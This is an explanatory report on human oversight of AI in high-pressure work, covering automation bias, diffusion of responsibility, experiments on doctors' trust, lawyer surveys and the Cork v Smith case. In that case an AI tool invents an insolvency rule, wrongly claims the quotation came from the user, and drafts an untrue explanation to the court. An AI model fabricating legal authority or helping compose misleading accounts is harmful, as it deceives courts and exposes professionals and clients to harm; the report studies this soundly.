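# Human oversight of AI in high-pressure professional work: responsibility, trust and escalation

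## What oversight, responsibility and escalation mean at work

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system in use and has the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. In professional work, this mostly means checking. A lawyer reads a brief that a language model drafted, a radiologist rechecks the parts of a scan that a detection tool marked, and an engineer reviews generated code before it goes live. The checker usually has a deadline, and the output may contain hallucinations, which are false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. When the checker misses an error, someone has to take responsibility for it.

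Organisations that work this way face two questions: whether staff trust an AI tool more, or more wisely, when they know who is responsible for its output, and what makes an escalation path work. An escalation path is the agreed route by which a worker passes a problem to someone with more authority or knowledge. Researchers had studied parts of both questions long before language models, often in cockpits and control rooms, and much of the vocabulary comes from those settings.

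### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In this framework, an organisation must assign someone to oversight and train them for it. The job consists of monitoring and intervention. To monitor, the overseer must receive information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need, among other things, authority, which is the power to change, reject or stop the work. The paper's template for documenting an oversight arrangement separates authority from responsibility, which is the duty to ensure that a piece of work is right and to answer for it if it is not.

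A worker can easily have a duty without the power or information to carry it out. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts an example that did not involve AI, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining pumps. The plant's management had decided to keep the reactor running even though a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks. Elish judges that the operators knew the system was malfunctioning but had neither enough information nor enough authority to fix it. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

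*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a stricter list of conditions from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. An effective overseer has causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (for instance, they are not exhausted) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Telling people they are responsible can at best improve their intentions. It does not provide the other three conditions, which limits what a clear assignment of responsibility can do on its own.

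Taking away people's authority also seems to weaken their sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to pick a remedy from a list of six. An AI system greyed out the remedies it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last round, every remedy led to a crash. Afterwards, people with a single option felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less of a cause of the crash than everyone else. They had also made better decisions, because the AI had left them only the correct option. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility between people with two, four and six options, so narrowing the choice did not reduce it as long as some real choice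 remained. The participants were not professionals and no real drone was at stake, so the result may not carry over to a hospital.

### Trust, and what a deadline does to checking

Trust in a tool here means reliance, or how readily someone uses its output without redoing the work. Trust can be too low or too high. Suppose a tool summarises 98 in 100 routine contracts correctly but only 70 in 100 unusual ones. A paralegal who rereads every routine contract in full loses most of the tool's benefit, while one who accepts the summaries of unusual contracts unchecked lets through 30 bad ones in every 100. Calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its reliability on the task justifies, so the paralegal ought to trust this one more on routine contracts than on unusual ones. Simply raising trust could easily make things worse, because the paralegal might then check fewer of the unusual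 contracts.

Good tools make calibration harder. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, started from the idea that people have less incentive to put in effort themselves as AI help improves. He warns that workers may "fall asleep at the wheel" and follow recommendations without deliberation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s to describe people who let an automated aid replace their own search for information. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites psychological research that finds causes beyond interface design, including motivation, organisation and the circumstances of the work. The employer that deploys the tool controls these other causes, and the vendor can do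 little about them.

Time pressure is one such circumstance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. A deadline cuts this short, and where approval is the default, an overseer who runs out of time approves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

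A high volume of approval requests can do similar damage more slowly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) working across company boundaries, calls this oversight saturation. After enough requests, fatigue turns review into a reflex, and this can go on long before reviewers miss any particular failure. The paper bases this claim on known mechanisms, not a measurement. The evidence here also doesn't show how much a given deadline reduces checking, since everyone in the drone experiment had the same seven seconds.

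Automation bias would lead staff to report no doubts about a tool because they have none. An empty incident log may therefore mean that the tool is working well, or that nobody is checking its output carefully.

### Why staff may keep a doubt to themselves

Someone who does notice an error may still say nothing because of diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's sense of duty when several people share a task. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) recounts the classic 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané as a test case for simulated people. Participants discussed college life over headphones. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help until the voice broke off. The more bystanders there were, the slower and less likely a participant was to respond.

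*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formally defines diffusion of responsibility as a situation in which two agents are responsible at once. For example, suppose two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Two people who review the same AI output are in a similar position, because an error gets out only if both let it pass, and each may count on the other to stop it. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system and found a risk of diffusion between its two designated overseers. The prediction is that a second checker may add fewer reports than a manager expects, and could even reduce them, unless one of the two clearly has the job of reporting.

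It is less clear whether the AI tool counts as one of the "others". *Idle Minds* (2025), a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that the effect of AI on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on an earlier experiment in which people who worked with robots looked for defects less attentively than people who worked alone, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. This suggests that making people feel responsible may not be enough to improve checking.

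Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame after a failure in a system they had little control over. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish doesn't claim that every automated system produces one. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly, she argues, because months of inquiry had already traced the fault before the accidents became public. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to present-day AI with the case of a nurse whose job has become being the human in the loop. A medical chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take, and the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

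Two recent sets of experiments seem to disagree about how an AI's involvement affects the responsibility people assign to a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people judged a bank team whose loan processing had gone wrong, without being told which member had caused the error. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, partly because they saw the AI as having less autonomy. The same was true in the last study, where participants imagined being on the team themselves and took 55.6 points of responsibility out of 100 alongside an AI and 45.3 alongside a colleague. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults to judge the human reviewer in a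 fictional legal decision. The reviewer's responsibility fell as the AI's part grew, from an average of 5.56 on a seven-point scale where the AI only searched and organised documents to 3.87 where it did most of the analysis.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Liu and Li changed the reviewer's authority and chances to intervene along with the AI's role, and their participants read about all three. The bank scenarios left unclear who had controlled what. Perhaps observers excuse a reviewer they know lacked control, but blame one when they have to guess how much control the reviewer had, as newspaper readers in 1979 mostly had to. Liu and Li acknowledge, however, that their design cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

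Neither experiment tested whether anyone would report a doubt. The idea of the crumple zone suggests that a worker who expects to take the blame has a good reason to put a doubt on record early, but an equally good reason to keep quiet once something has slipped through. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how the workplace treats people who speak up.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit an error or raise a doubt without punishment. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School set out the idea in its usual form in a 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what learning requires, such as asking for help and talking about mistakes. Such teams should also make more reports about AI tools, including mistaken ones, so a rise in reported errors after a change of manager need not mean that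 the tool has got worse.

AI may add a social risk to reporting errors. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* argues that coworkers may see a colleague's use of AI as a way of dodging responsibility, because they find it hard to tell whose work the result is. This bears on reporting, though the argument isn't about it, because anyone who reports nearly sending out a tool's mistake has to admit to having used the tool. *The Human-in-the-Loop Experience*, a practitioner article from the Association for Business Psychology (ABP), adds that reviewers can be unsure whether their employer expects them to trust the technology or challenge it. It recommends a culture in which people feel able to question AI outputs, but doesn't test whether this works.

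### An escalation in four steps

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. An escalation there might begin when a radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed. She can correct that patient's report herself, but she can't repair the tool, so if she suspects a pattern, she tells a clinical safety officer who tracks the tool's errors across many patients. This step is surfacing, when an error or doubt becomes known to someone who can act on it. Mentioning the problem to a colleague who can do nothing about it is not surfacing. Then someone acts. For example, a governance committee might restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead might suspend it for the affected use and report the fault to the vendor. Finally, the radiologist learns what they decided and whether she was right.

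An escalation can fail at any of these points, though a failure to notice the problem is the most obvious. At Three Mile Island, the filters in the feedwater system had repeatedly caused problems. According to Elish, plant management ignored them, and more vigilance in the control room would not have changed how management responded.

The radiologist needs a reply to her report, though a busy department will be tempted to treat it as a courtesy and leave it out. Without one, she cannot tell whether the tool or her own reading was at fault, and she has no better basis for trusting the tool next time. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see. Someone who has reported three problems and heard nothing may also reasonably decide, with a full list of scans waiting, that the next problem isn't worth the ten minutes it takes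 to report.

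## Does clear responsibility change how far staff trust AI?

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) used a randomised experiment to test three ways of telling doctors who is responsible for a diagnosis made with an AI tool: saying that they are fully responsible, saying that they share responsibility with the tool's developers, or raising the subject only when they disagree with the tool. Doctors who were reminded when they disagreed with the tool made better diagnoses. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference.

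### An experiment with four groups of doctors

Tianya Liu and Ji Wu, of the business school at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, ran the experiment online in December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors and dropped nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing exam.

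For each case, the doctor gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The screen then showed a diagnosis and its reasoning from GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor moved on to the next case. If they differed, the doctor could revise the first diagnosis and rate their confidence again.

Before they started, doctors in three of the groups read a statement that divided responsibility between them and the AI's developers. In the "full" group, the statement placed responsibility on the doctor, and in the "equal" group it split responsibility evenly. In the "dynamic" group, a reminder about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group got no such message.

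| Group | Share of final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got 1.25 more cases out of ten right than the control group (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1, p = .004). This difference would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons between the groups. The equal group got about one fewer case right than the control group, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = .07), and Liu and Wu call it suggestive. For the full-responsibility group, the interval runs from 0.9 fewer correct cases than the control group to one more. With 24 doctors per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the full-responsibility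 statement.

The last column of the table shows Liu and Wu's measure of calibration. They rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1 and took the absolute difference between it and accuracy. For example, a doctor whose average confidence is 5.5 out of 7 (0.75 after rescaling) and who gets six cases in ten right has a gap of 0.15, the same as the control group's average.

The paper defines this measure for a single diagnosis, but an average as low as 0.040 would then require doctors to give almost full confidence to every right answer and almost none to every wrong one, which is hard to believe. The figures make more sense as a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy. If so, they measure whether doctors were overconfident overall, not whether they could tell which of their answers were wrong. Checkers need that ability to know which cases to pass on to someone else.

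Members of the equal group were wrong about half the time, so a gap of 0.383 probably means their average confidence was near 0.88, or above 6 on the original scale. They were therefore probably the most overconfident group as well as the least accurate. But this was confidence in their own final diagnosis, and a doctor can be very sure of a diagnosis without trusting the AI that commented on it very much.

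### What the doctors' choices say about trust

The experiment can't show whether clear responsibility changes how much doctors say they trust AI, because Liu and Wu report trust ratings only from before the first case. They also report how often doctors agreed with the AI's advice and how often doctors changed their diagnosis in response, which both come closer to measuring trust in the sense of reliance.

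On both measures, the equal and dynamic groups relied on the AI more than the control and full-responsibility groups did. Reliance did not differ significantly between the equal and dynamic groups, but the dynamic group ended up 22 percentage points more accurate. First diagnoses had been about equally good in every group. So the dynamic group seems to have chosen better when to rely on the AI, rather than relying on it more, which is close to what calibrated trust means.

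Oddly, the equal group revised more often than the control group but may still have ended up less accurate. This could happen if its members swapped correct diagnoses for wrong ones. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right on the ten cases, so it is hard to tell whether these doctors followed bad advice or misused good advice.

Both groups also reported a lighter mental load and more effective collaboration than the other two groups, and they claimed less of the credit. A hospital that judged these arrangements by asking staff how well they collaborated with the AI might have rated the best and the worst about equally.

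Liu and Wu suggest that diffusion of responsibility may explain the equal group's results, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether doctors felt less responsible, so this remains a guess. The reminder that helped the dynamic group carried a message about responsibility, but it also arrived exactly when the doctor had a reason to think again. A neutral prompt to recheck the case might have worked just as well. Another group with such a prompt would have separated the effect of the message from that of the timing.

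The doctors in the experiment also faced no real consequences for their answers. The cases were exam questions, no patient could come to harm, and the doctors were only told on screen that they had "full responsibility". In a hospital, that responsibility could expose a doctor to a complaint or a lawsuit, which might make her more careful or simply more defensive. The doctors knew which arrangement they were working under, and seven in eight were 40 or younger. The paper describes simple randomisation, but that would put exactly 24 people in each of four groups only about once in a thousand tries, so the platform probably balanced the groups by some rule.

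The reminder may also be hard to transfer to other work. A disagreement sets it off, so the doctor has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A lawyer who starts from an AI draft has no first answer of her own to compare it with. The reminder also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because matching diagnoses went through without another look. Liu and Wu warn that doctors might stop noticing the reminders over time, as they do with other alerts.

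### A required signature

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) measured trust after varying responsibility. The researchers showed 292 people in Germany a fictional tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some versions required a signature acknowledging the prediction and confirming the planned preventive measures. The researchers expected this to reduce trust, because signing makes a doctor answerable for the system's advice.

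The signature had almost no effect on trust. The estimated change was 0.02 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from -0.17 to 0.22. Trust was about half a point higher when the tool explained its risk score and about a quarter of a point higher when it gave detailed treatment advice. The signature did make participants see the tool as more of a threat to their professional role, for instance by reducing their control over clinical decisions.

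This is the most direct test of the idea that clear responsibility builds trust, and the result counts against that idea. But 278 of the participants were medical students, who had never had to answer for such a decision as qualified doctors. They also only read about the signature, and the data date from 2022 and 2023, before many of them would have had much experience with AI at work. The experiment measured what people thought of the tool, not how carefully they would check it. Doctors who have to sign for a decision may read the tool's output more closely even if their trust in it stays the same.

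### What clinicians give as their reasons

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 staff at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands, 25 in individual interviews and 15 in focus groups. Most were clinicians, and the rest were AI developers and administrators. Twenty-eight of the 40 thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 held both views. The two views are compatible, but they leave much undecided about who is responsible for what after an error.

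The clinicians mostly worried about blame. A doctor who signs treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" if the AI's advice is wrong. A junior doctor who used a tool for reading chest X-rays expected that after an unnecessary invasive test "patients might blame me, not the system". One developer wanted an agreed protocol for flagging when a triage system had put a patient in the wrong place in the queue, because it was unclear whether to call that a user error or a fault in the algorithm. Staff also worried that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents did not include the AI's audit logs.

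When the same people explained why they distrusted a tool's output, they tended to cite missing explanations rather than unclear accountability. A biomedical scientist described a blood-analysis system that flagged an odd pattern in red blood cells without saying what was abnormal about them. The laboratory had to investigate by hand and was left unsure how far to trust the result. This complaint fits what Ackerhans and colleagues found in their experiment. The link between unclear accountability and distrust is weaker here, and appears mainly in the researchers' own warning that gaps in accountability may erode confidence.

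*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) makes the link more explicit. It is based on interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. Their trust in AI depended on clear accountability, but also on transparency, evidence that the tool works on local patients, and the institution's endorsement. The interviews can't show how much each of these conditions matters. A hospital that formally endorses a tool will often validate it and name someone responsible for it at the same time, so staff rarely see one without the others.

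A survey of acute care staff suggests that their trust in AI depends heavily on the patient's condition. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11 of them. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse and 44% for both critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis. The clinician is responsible for the patient in all four cases, so a change in who is responsible cannot explain the drop. However, a mistake with a sicker patient has worse consequences for everyone, including the clinician who has to explain it.

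The main barriers in this study were overreliance, poor training and doubts about data quality. The sample was small and self-selected, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of the kind of alert the interviewees assessed, and they acknowledge that this could have made them more favourable towards such tools.

*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how trustworthy clinicians rated an AI system in an intensive care case, an emergency triage case and a cancer case. This need not contradict the survey in Atlanta. The experiment included only 68 German clinicians, who each read just one case, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The clinicians in Atlanta rated every situation and could compare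 them directly.

Unclear accountability may not cause distrust, even when clinicians give it as a reason. The interviewers in Jordan asked everyone about both accountability and trust, which makes people more likely to connect the two. Distrust could also cause the concern about accountability, because a doctor who already distrusts a tool has more reason to wonder who will answer for its mistakes. And people are often wrong about what would change their own behaviour. A hospital could test this by introducing the same tool on several wards, naming a responsible person on only some of them, and comparing how often staff accept the tool's good and bad advice.

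### Who loses trust when an error comes to light

Staff may also judge a tool by what happens when a mistake surfaces. The closest evidence comes from *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants, recruited online, each played a student planning courses with a human adviser. For about half of them, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Some advisers then found the problem by checking a rule book, and others by asking an AI assistant to check the plan. In a third arrangement, the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the problem unprompted. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

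Participants trusted the adviser less after an error, even though the error did no lasting harm. When the adviser worked without AI, the average rating was 85 out of 100 if there had been no error and 64 if there had. When the adviser called on the AI, the ratings were 83 and 67. After an error, participants were also less willing to use the adviser again and rated the adviser lower for expertise, integrity and goodwill.

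Trust in the AI was about the same whether it had corrected an error or found nothing to correct, while trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell slightly on two of three measures. After a mistake, willingness to use the adviser again dropped by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale without AI, by 1.2 when the adviser had asked the AI to check and by 0.6 when the AI had stepped in by itself. The difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant, so these figures do not establish that the AI limited the loss. With about 26 people in each of the six groups, Kim and colleagues could not rule out a small effect.

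The participants' reaction seems fairly reasonable. An adviser who misses an invalid course is probably a bit less reliable than one who has made no visible mistake. One successful correction is also weak evidence about an AI, especially since the participants never saw it fail. But they could not see errors that nobody caught. Clients cannot tell an adviser whose mistakes stay hidden from one who makes none, so experts can protect their reputations by hiding errors. An organisation that wants errors to surface quickly has to account for that incentive.

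It is uncertain how far this applies to staff. The participants received the advice rather than producing it, and Kim and colleagues inferred whom they held responsible from their trust ratings instead of asking them directly. In most professional oversight, a person catches the AI's mistake, which reverses the roles in this experiment. The experiment also didn't compare errors that surface within minutes with errors that surface weeks later, so it is unclear whether speed itself protects trust. The result does fit the bank experiments by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, in which people held a human more responsible for an error when the human's teammate was an AI.

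### What lawyers tell the companies that survey them

Surveys of lawyers cover trust and accountability more directly, but they all come from companies with something to sell. 8am, which published the *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), sells software to law firms. Heidrick (2026), who works for 8am, gives more of the report's figures in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*, which is sponsored content for the District of Columbia Bar. Ironclad, which published the *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), sells contract software, and The Akron Legal News gives further results from that report. Morae's *Only 33% of legal professionals trust the results of AI-assisted legal work* presents a survey by a firm that sells consulting and data services to legal departments.

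Two more surveys come from companies that sell human lawyers' time. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* covers one by Factor, which offers AI contract review checked by a team of people. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) covers the other, by Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm.

| Company | Respondents | Answer on trust | Reported by |
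|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | Over 200 in-house and law firm leaders | 22.1% have high trust in outputs | Artificial Lawyer |
| Paragon Legal | Over 250 legal professionals | About 20% have high trust, 42% little or none | Legal Cheek |
| Morae | Senior legal professionals | 33% trust the results | Morae |
| 8am | Over 1,300 legal professionals | 39% call lack of trust in results a significant barrier | Heidrick |
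| Ironclad | Senior legal leaders | 99% trust the technology | The Akron Legal News |

The trust figures, which range from about 20% to 99%, are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. "High trust in outputs" is a much stricter test than "trust the technology", and the 99% figure is for general counsel and other leaders, who may well have chosen the tools themselves. The results also tend to suit the publisher's business. The seller of AI contract software found near-universal trust, while the two companies that supply people found that lawyers want people to check the AI.

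Access to AI tools has grown quickly. Factor's survey found broad access at 83% of respondents' organisations, up from 61% in 2025. In 8am's survey, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of Factor's respondents felt very confident using AI for legal work, and that some lawyers are unsure how to verify its output.

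Low trust may be justified. About 70% of outputs still needed targeted edits or extensive rework in Factor's survey, and 67% of Paragon's respondents had to override or correct AI-generated legal work.

According to Heidrick, only 9% of firms have a written AI policy that they actively enforce, and more than half have provided no training in responsible use. Ironclad found that 49% have robust policies for dealing with errors, though its question didn't cover enforcement. These headline figures don't show whether clear rules affect trust, because none of them compares trust at firms that enforce a policy with trust at firms that don't.

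In Ironclad's survey, 96% of respondents said they would use AI more if accountability for errors were clearly defined. But 99% of legal leaders in the same survey already trust the technology, so clearer accountability could do little to reduce distrust among them. It might instead make them willing to use a tool they already trust. The question is also easy to agree with, because it asks people to imagine an improvement without giving anything up. Ironclad sells AI software, so it would welcome that answer.

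When Paragon asked lawyers what would increase their confidence in AI-generated work, 41% chose mandatory human sign-off, 20% chose explainable decisions, and 15% said that nothing would make them trust AI. The German experiment posed a different question, which may explain why a required signature left trust unchanged there while explanations raised it. The German participants would have had to sign for the tool's output themselves, while a lawyer who asks for mandatory sign-off may be picturing a colleague who checks the work first. That check is a reason to trust the document, but it doesn't make the tool more reliable. Adding a second checker also risks diffusion of responsibility.

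Lawyers also disagree about who should answer for an error. Canadian Lawyer's *Human oversight remains key in legal profession's adoption of artificial intelligence* covers an earlier Paragon survey of 500 legal professionals and business leaders. If a legal mistake followed an AI recommendation, 64% would hold the organisation liable and 60% the professional who oversaw the tool. As at the NHS trust, some respondents must have chosen both.

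People may use a tool even if they distrust it. ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* reports that 36% of respondents to that same earlier survey had used AI-generated insights they did not fully trust. It matters whether they checked those insights before acting on them, but the survey figures don't show this.

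## Cork v Smith: a junior lawyer, two supervisors and two false letters

Many of the lawyers in Paragon Legal's survey said mandatory human sign-off would make them more confident in AI-generated work. In March 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons sent the High Court in London a letter that a partner and a senior associate had approved. It quoted an insolvency rule that an AI tool had made up. When the court pointed this out, the firm sent a second letter with a false explanation. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026), the judge who received the letters, pieces together how this happened from witness statements, internal messages and 59 pages of a junior solicitor's chats with the tool.

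These records make it unusually clear who told whom what, and when. The main gap is that the junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, gave no statement. Nobody cross-examined the other witnesses, and the judge stresses that he is making no final findings of fact about any of the lawyers.

### The first letter

The application was routine. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and the court had to transfer his cases to someone else. Judges usually deal with such requests on paper, between other work. Nobody opposes them, so there is no lawyer on the other side to spot a mistake.

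The draft order would also have released the outgoing practitioner from liability. The law clearly allows this for a company's administrator, but the judge knew of no express power to do it for a liquidator. On 20 March, the court office emailed Pinsent Masons to ask what power the firm was relying on.

Lawyer A put the question to an AI tool that the firm was piloting. It first gave rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules as the rule on block transfers, but that rule is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, which the application had cited, and the tool described an express power of release in paragraph 5. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the tool produced a paragraph that read just like a real rule. The real paragraph 5 covers only who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator.

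The same answer included a warning that the wording might not be exact and that Lawyer A should check it on legislation.gov.uk, the government's free database, before using it in court. Lawyer A doesn't seem to have done this. They emailed the invented text to Samantha Poulton, the senior associate, as the answer to what they called a "strange query", without mentioning the tool or the warning.

Poulton had reason to be suspicious. The court had refused to release liquidators in an earlier matter, and she had searched the Insolvency Act then and found no express power. But she had also seen courts grant release, so she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed. She asked for a draft letter without looking up the rule.

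On 30 March, just back from holiday, Lawyer A had the tool draft the letter and sent it shortly after noon to Poulton and Steven Cottee, the partner. Cottee took the quotation at face value and replied at 1.10pm that the letter looked "good to go". Poulton approved it at 2.10pm after a cursory review, because Cottee had already checked it.

At 2.27pm, Lawyer A asked the tool again what the rule said. Four times over the next quarter of an hour, its answers advised checking the wording. A search for the text failed. One answer also wrongly claimed that the quotation had first come from Lawyer A. Lawyer A replied that the quotation was more of a paraphrase and asked whether to reword it. The answer was to quote the real rule or, failing that, to present the text openly as a paraphrase. Lawyer A seems to have removed the quotation marks but kept the italics and the words "provides as follows".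 Lawyer A sent the letter at 2.51pm, apparently without telling either supervisor about any of this.

### The second letter

The judge was surprised to learn of such a clear power in rules he regularly used. He looked up the paragraph online and in a textbook, then searched the Insolvency Rules for phrases from the quotation and found none. On 14 April, the court office told the firm that the quoted words did not exist and asked for an explanation.

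Lawyer A went back to the tool. Its first answer attributed the words to paragraph 8 of the same rule, which was also false. Lawyer A then pasted in the full text of rule 12.37, and this time the tool correctly answered that the quotation appeared nowhere in the rule and that the honest response was to admit this and withdraw the claim.

Lawyer A told the tool that they didn't want to mislead the court, but also had it remove an apology from the draft and add a reason for having cited paragraph 5. On the evidence before him, the judge considered the reason the tool supplied to be untrue, because nobody had followed that reasoning when preparing the first letter.

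Meanwhile, Poulton asked Lawyer A in a Teams message where the text had come from, and added that if it was a summary, the letter should explain that. Lawyer A answered "yeah it is". Poulton then told them to describe the text as a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z", and to apologise for the confusion. Lawyer A pasted Poulton's message into the tool, which replaced X, Y and Z with real provisions. Poulton's guess about what had happened became the firm's official account. The tool had added a note to one draft advising the firm to check that this account matched what had happened.

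Poulton approved the letter, which was dated 14 April and went to the court the next day. She did not show it to Cottee. On 16 April, the judge ordered the letters' author and the responsible partner to file witness statements, and he called a hearing. The hearing took place on 18 May, and he gave judgment on 22 May.

### What each of the three knew and checked

| | Lawyer A | Samantha Poulton | Steven Cottee |
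|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Recently qualified solicitor | Senior associate, a solicitor since 2018 | Partner since 2012 |
| Responsible for | The accuracy of their own work, including AI output | Running the matter with Lawyer A and checking Lawyer A's work | Supervising both associates |
| Knew about the AI | Used it for both letters | Knew that Lawyer A sometimes used AI, but not that they had used it here | Did not know |
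| Checks on the first letter | Apparently never compared the quotation with the rule | Brief review, without looking up the rule | Read it, without looking up the rule |
| Checks on the second letter | Revised the draft and had the tool look for typos | Checked the provisions it cited, but not the story of how the false text arose | Apparently never saw it |

The firm's AI policy made users "responsible and accountable" for work they produced with AI and required them to check the facts in it. It also required a suitably qualified person to check any such work done for clients. Despite these requirements, nobody opened the rule. The judgment calls the AI policy "current", so its wording in March may have been slightly different.

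This fits the experiment by Liu and Wu, in which telling doctors they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their diagnoses. But a single case can't show that such policies don't work, because an error that a policy prompts someone to catch before it leaves the office never leads to a court judgment.

The supervisors trusted Lawyer A and didn't know that this meant trusting an AI tool, so they had no chance to calibrate their trust in it. Knowing about the tool might not have helped Poulton much, since she said she was unaware of AI hallucinations at the time. The judge thought all three lawyers should have known the dangers of using AI for legal research.

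Lawyer A relied on the tool's legal claims but ignored its warnings about them. The judge wondered whether Lawyer A had a "misguided faith" in the tool, but could not understand why that faith didn't extend to the warnings. The phrasing of the warnings may be part of the explanation. Before the second letter, they mostly concerned the exact wording of the rule, and several came with an assurance that the substance was right. Someone who believed that assurance could think the quotation was merely inexact, and remove the quotation marks without suspecting that the power might not exist. This would not excuse the failure to check, but it suggests that a warning can be too mild to make anyone stop.

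### Where the doubt could have gone upward

Lawyer A could have passed on the tool's first warning on 20 March. Their email left room for Poulton to disagree but omitted the information that would have given her a reason to, so she had only a confident answer from a qualified colleague.

Poulton could then have told Cottee that she had once looked for this power and not found it, but the judgment doesn't record that she did. Her failed search was probably the best evidence inside the firm that something was wrong. The judge had never come across the power either, and his surprise prompted him to look up the rule. Poulton instead concluded that her colleague had done better research than she had.

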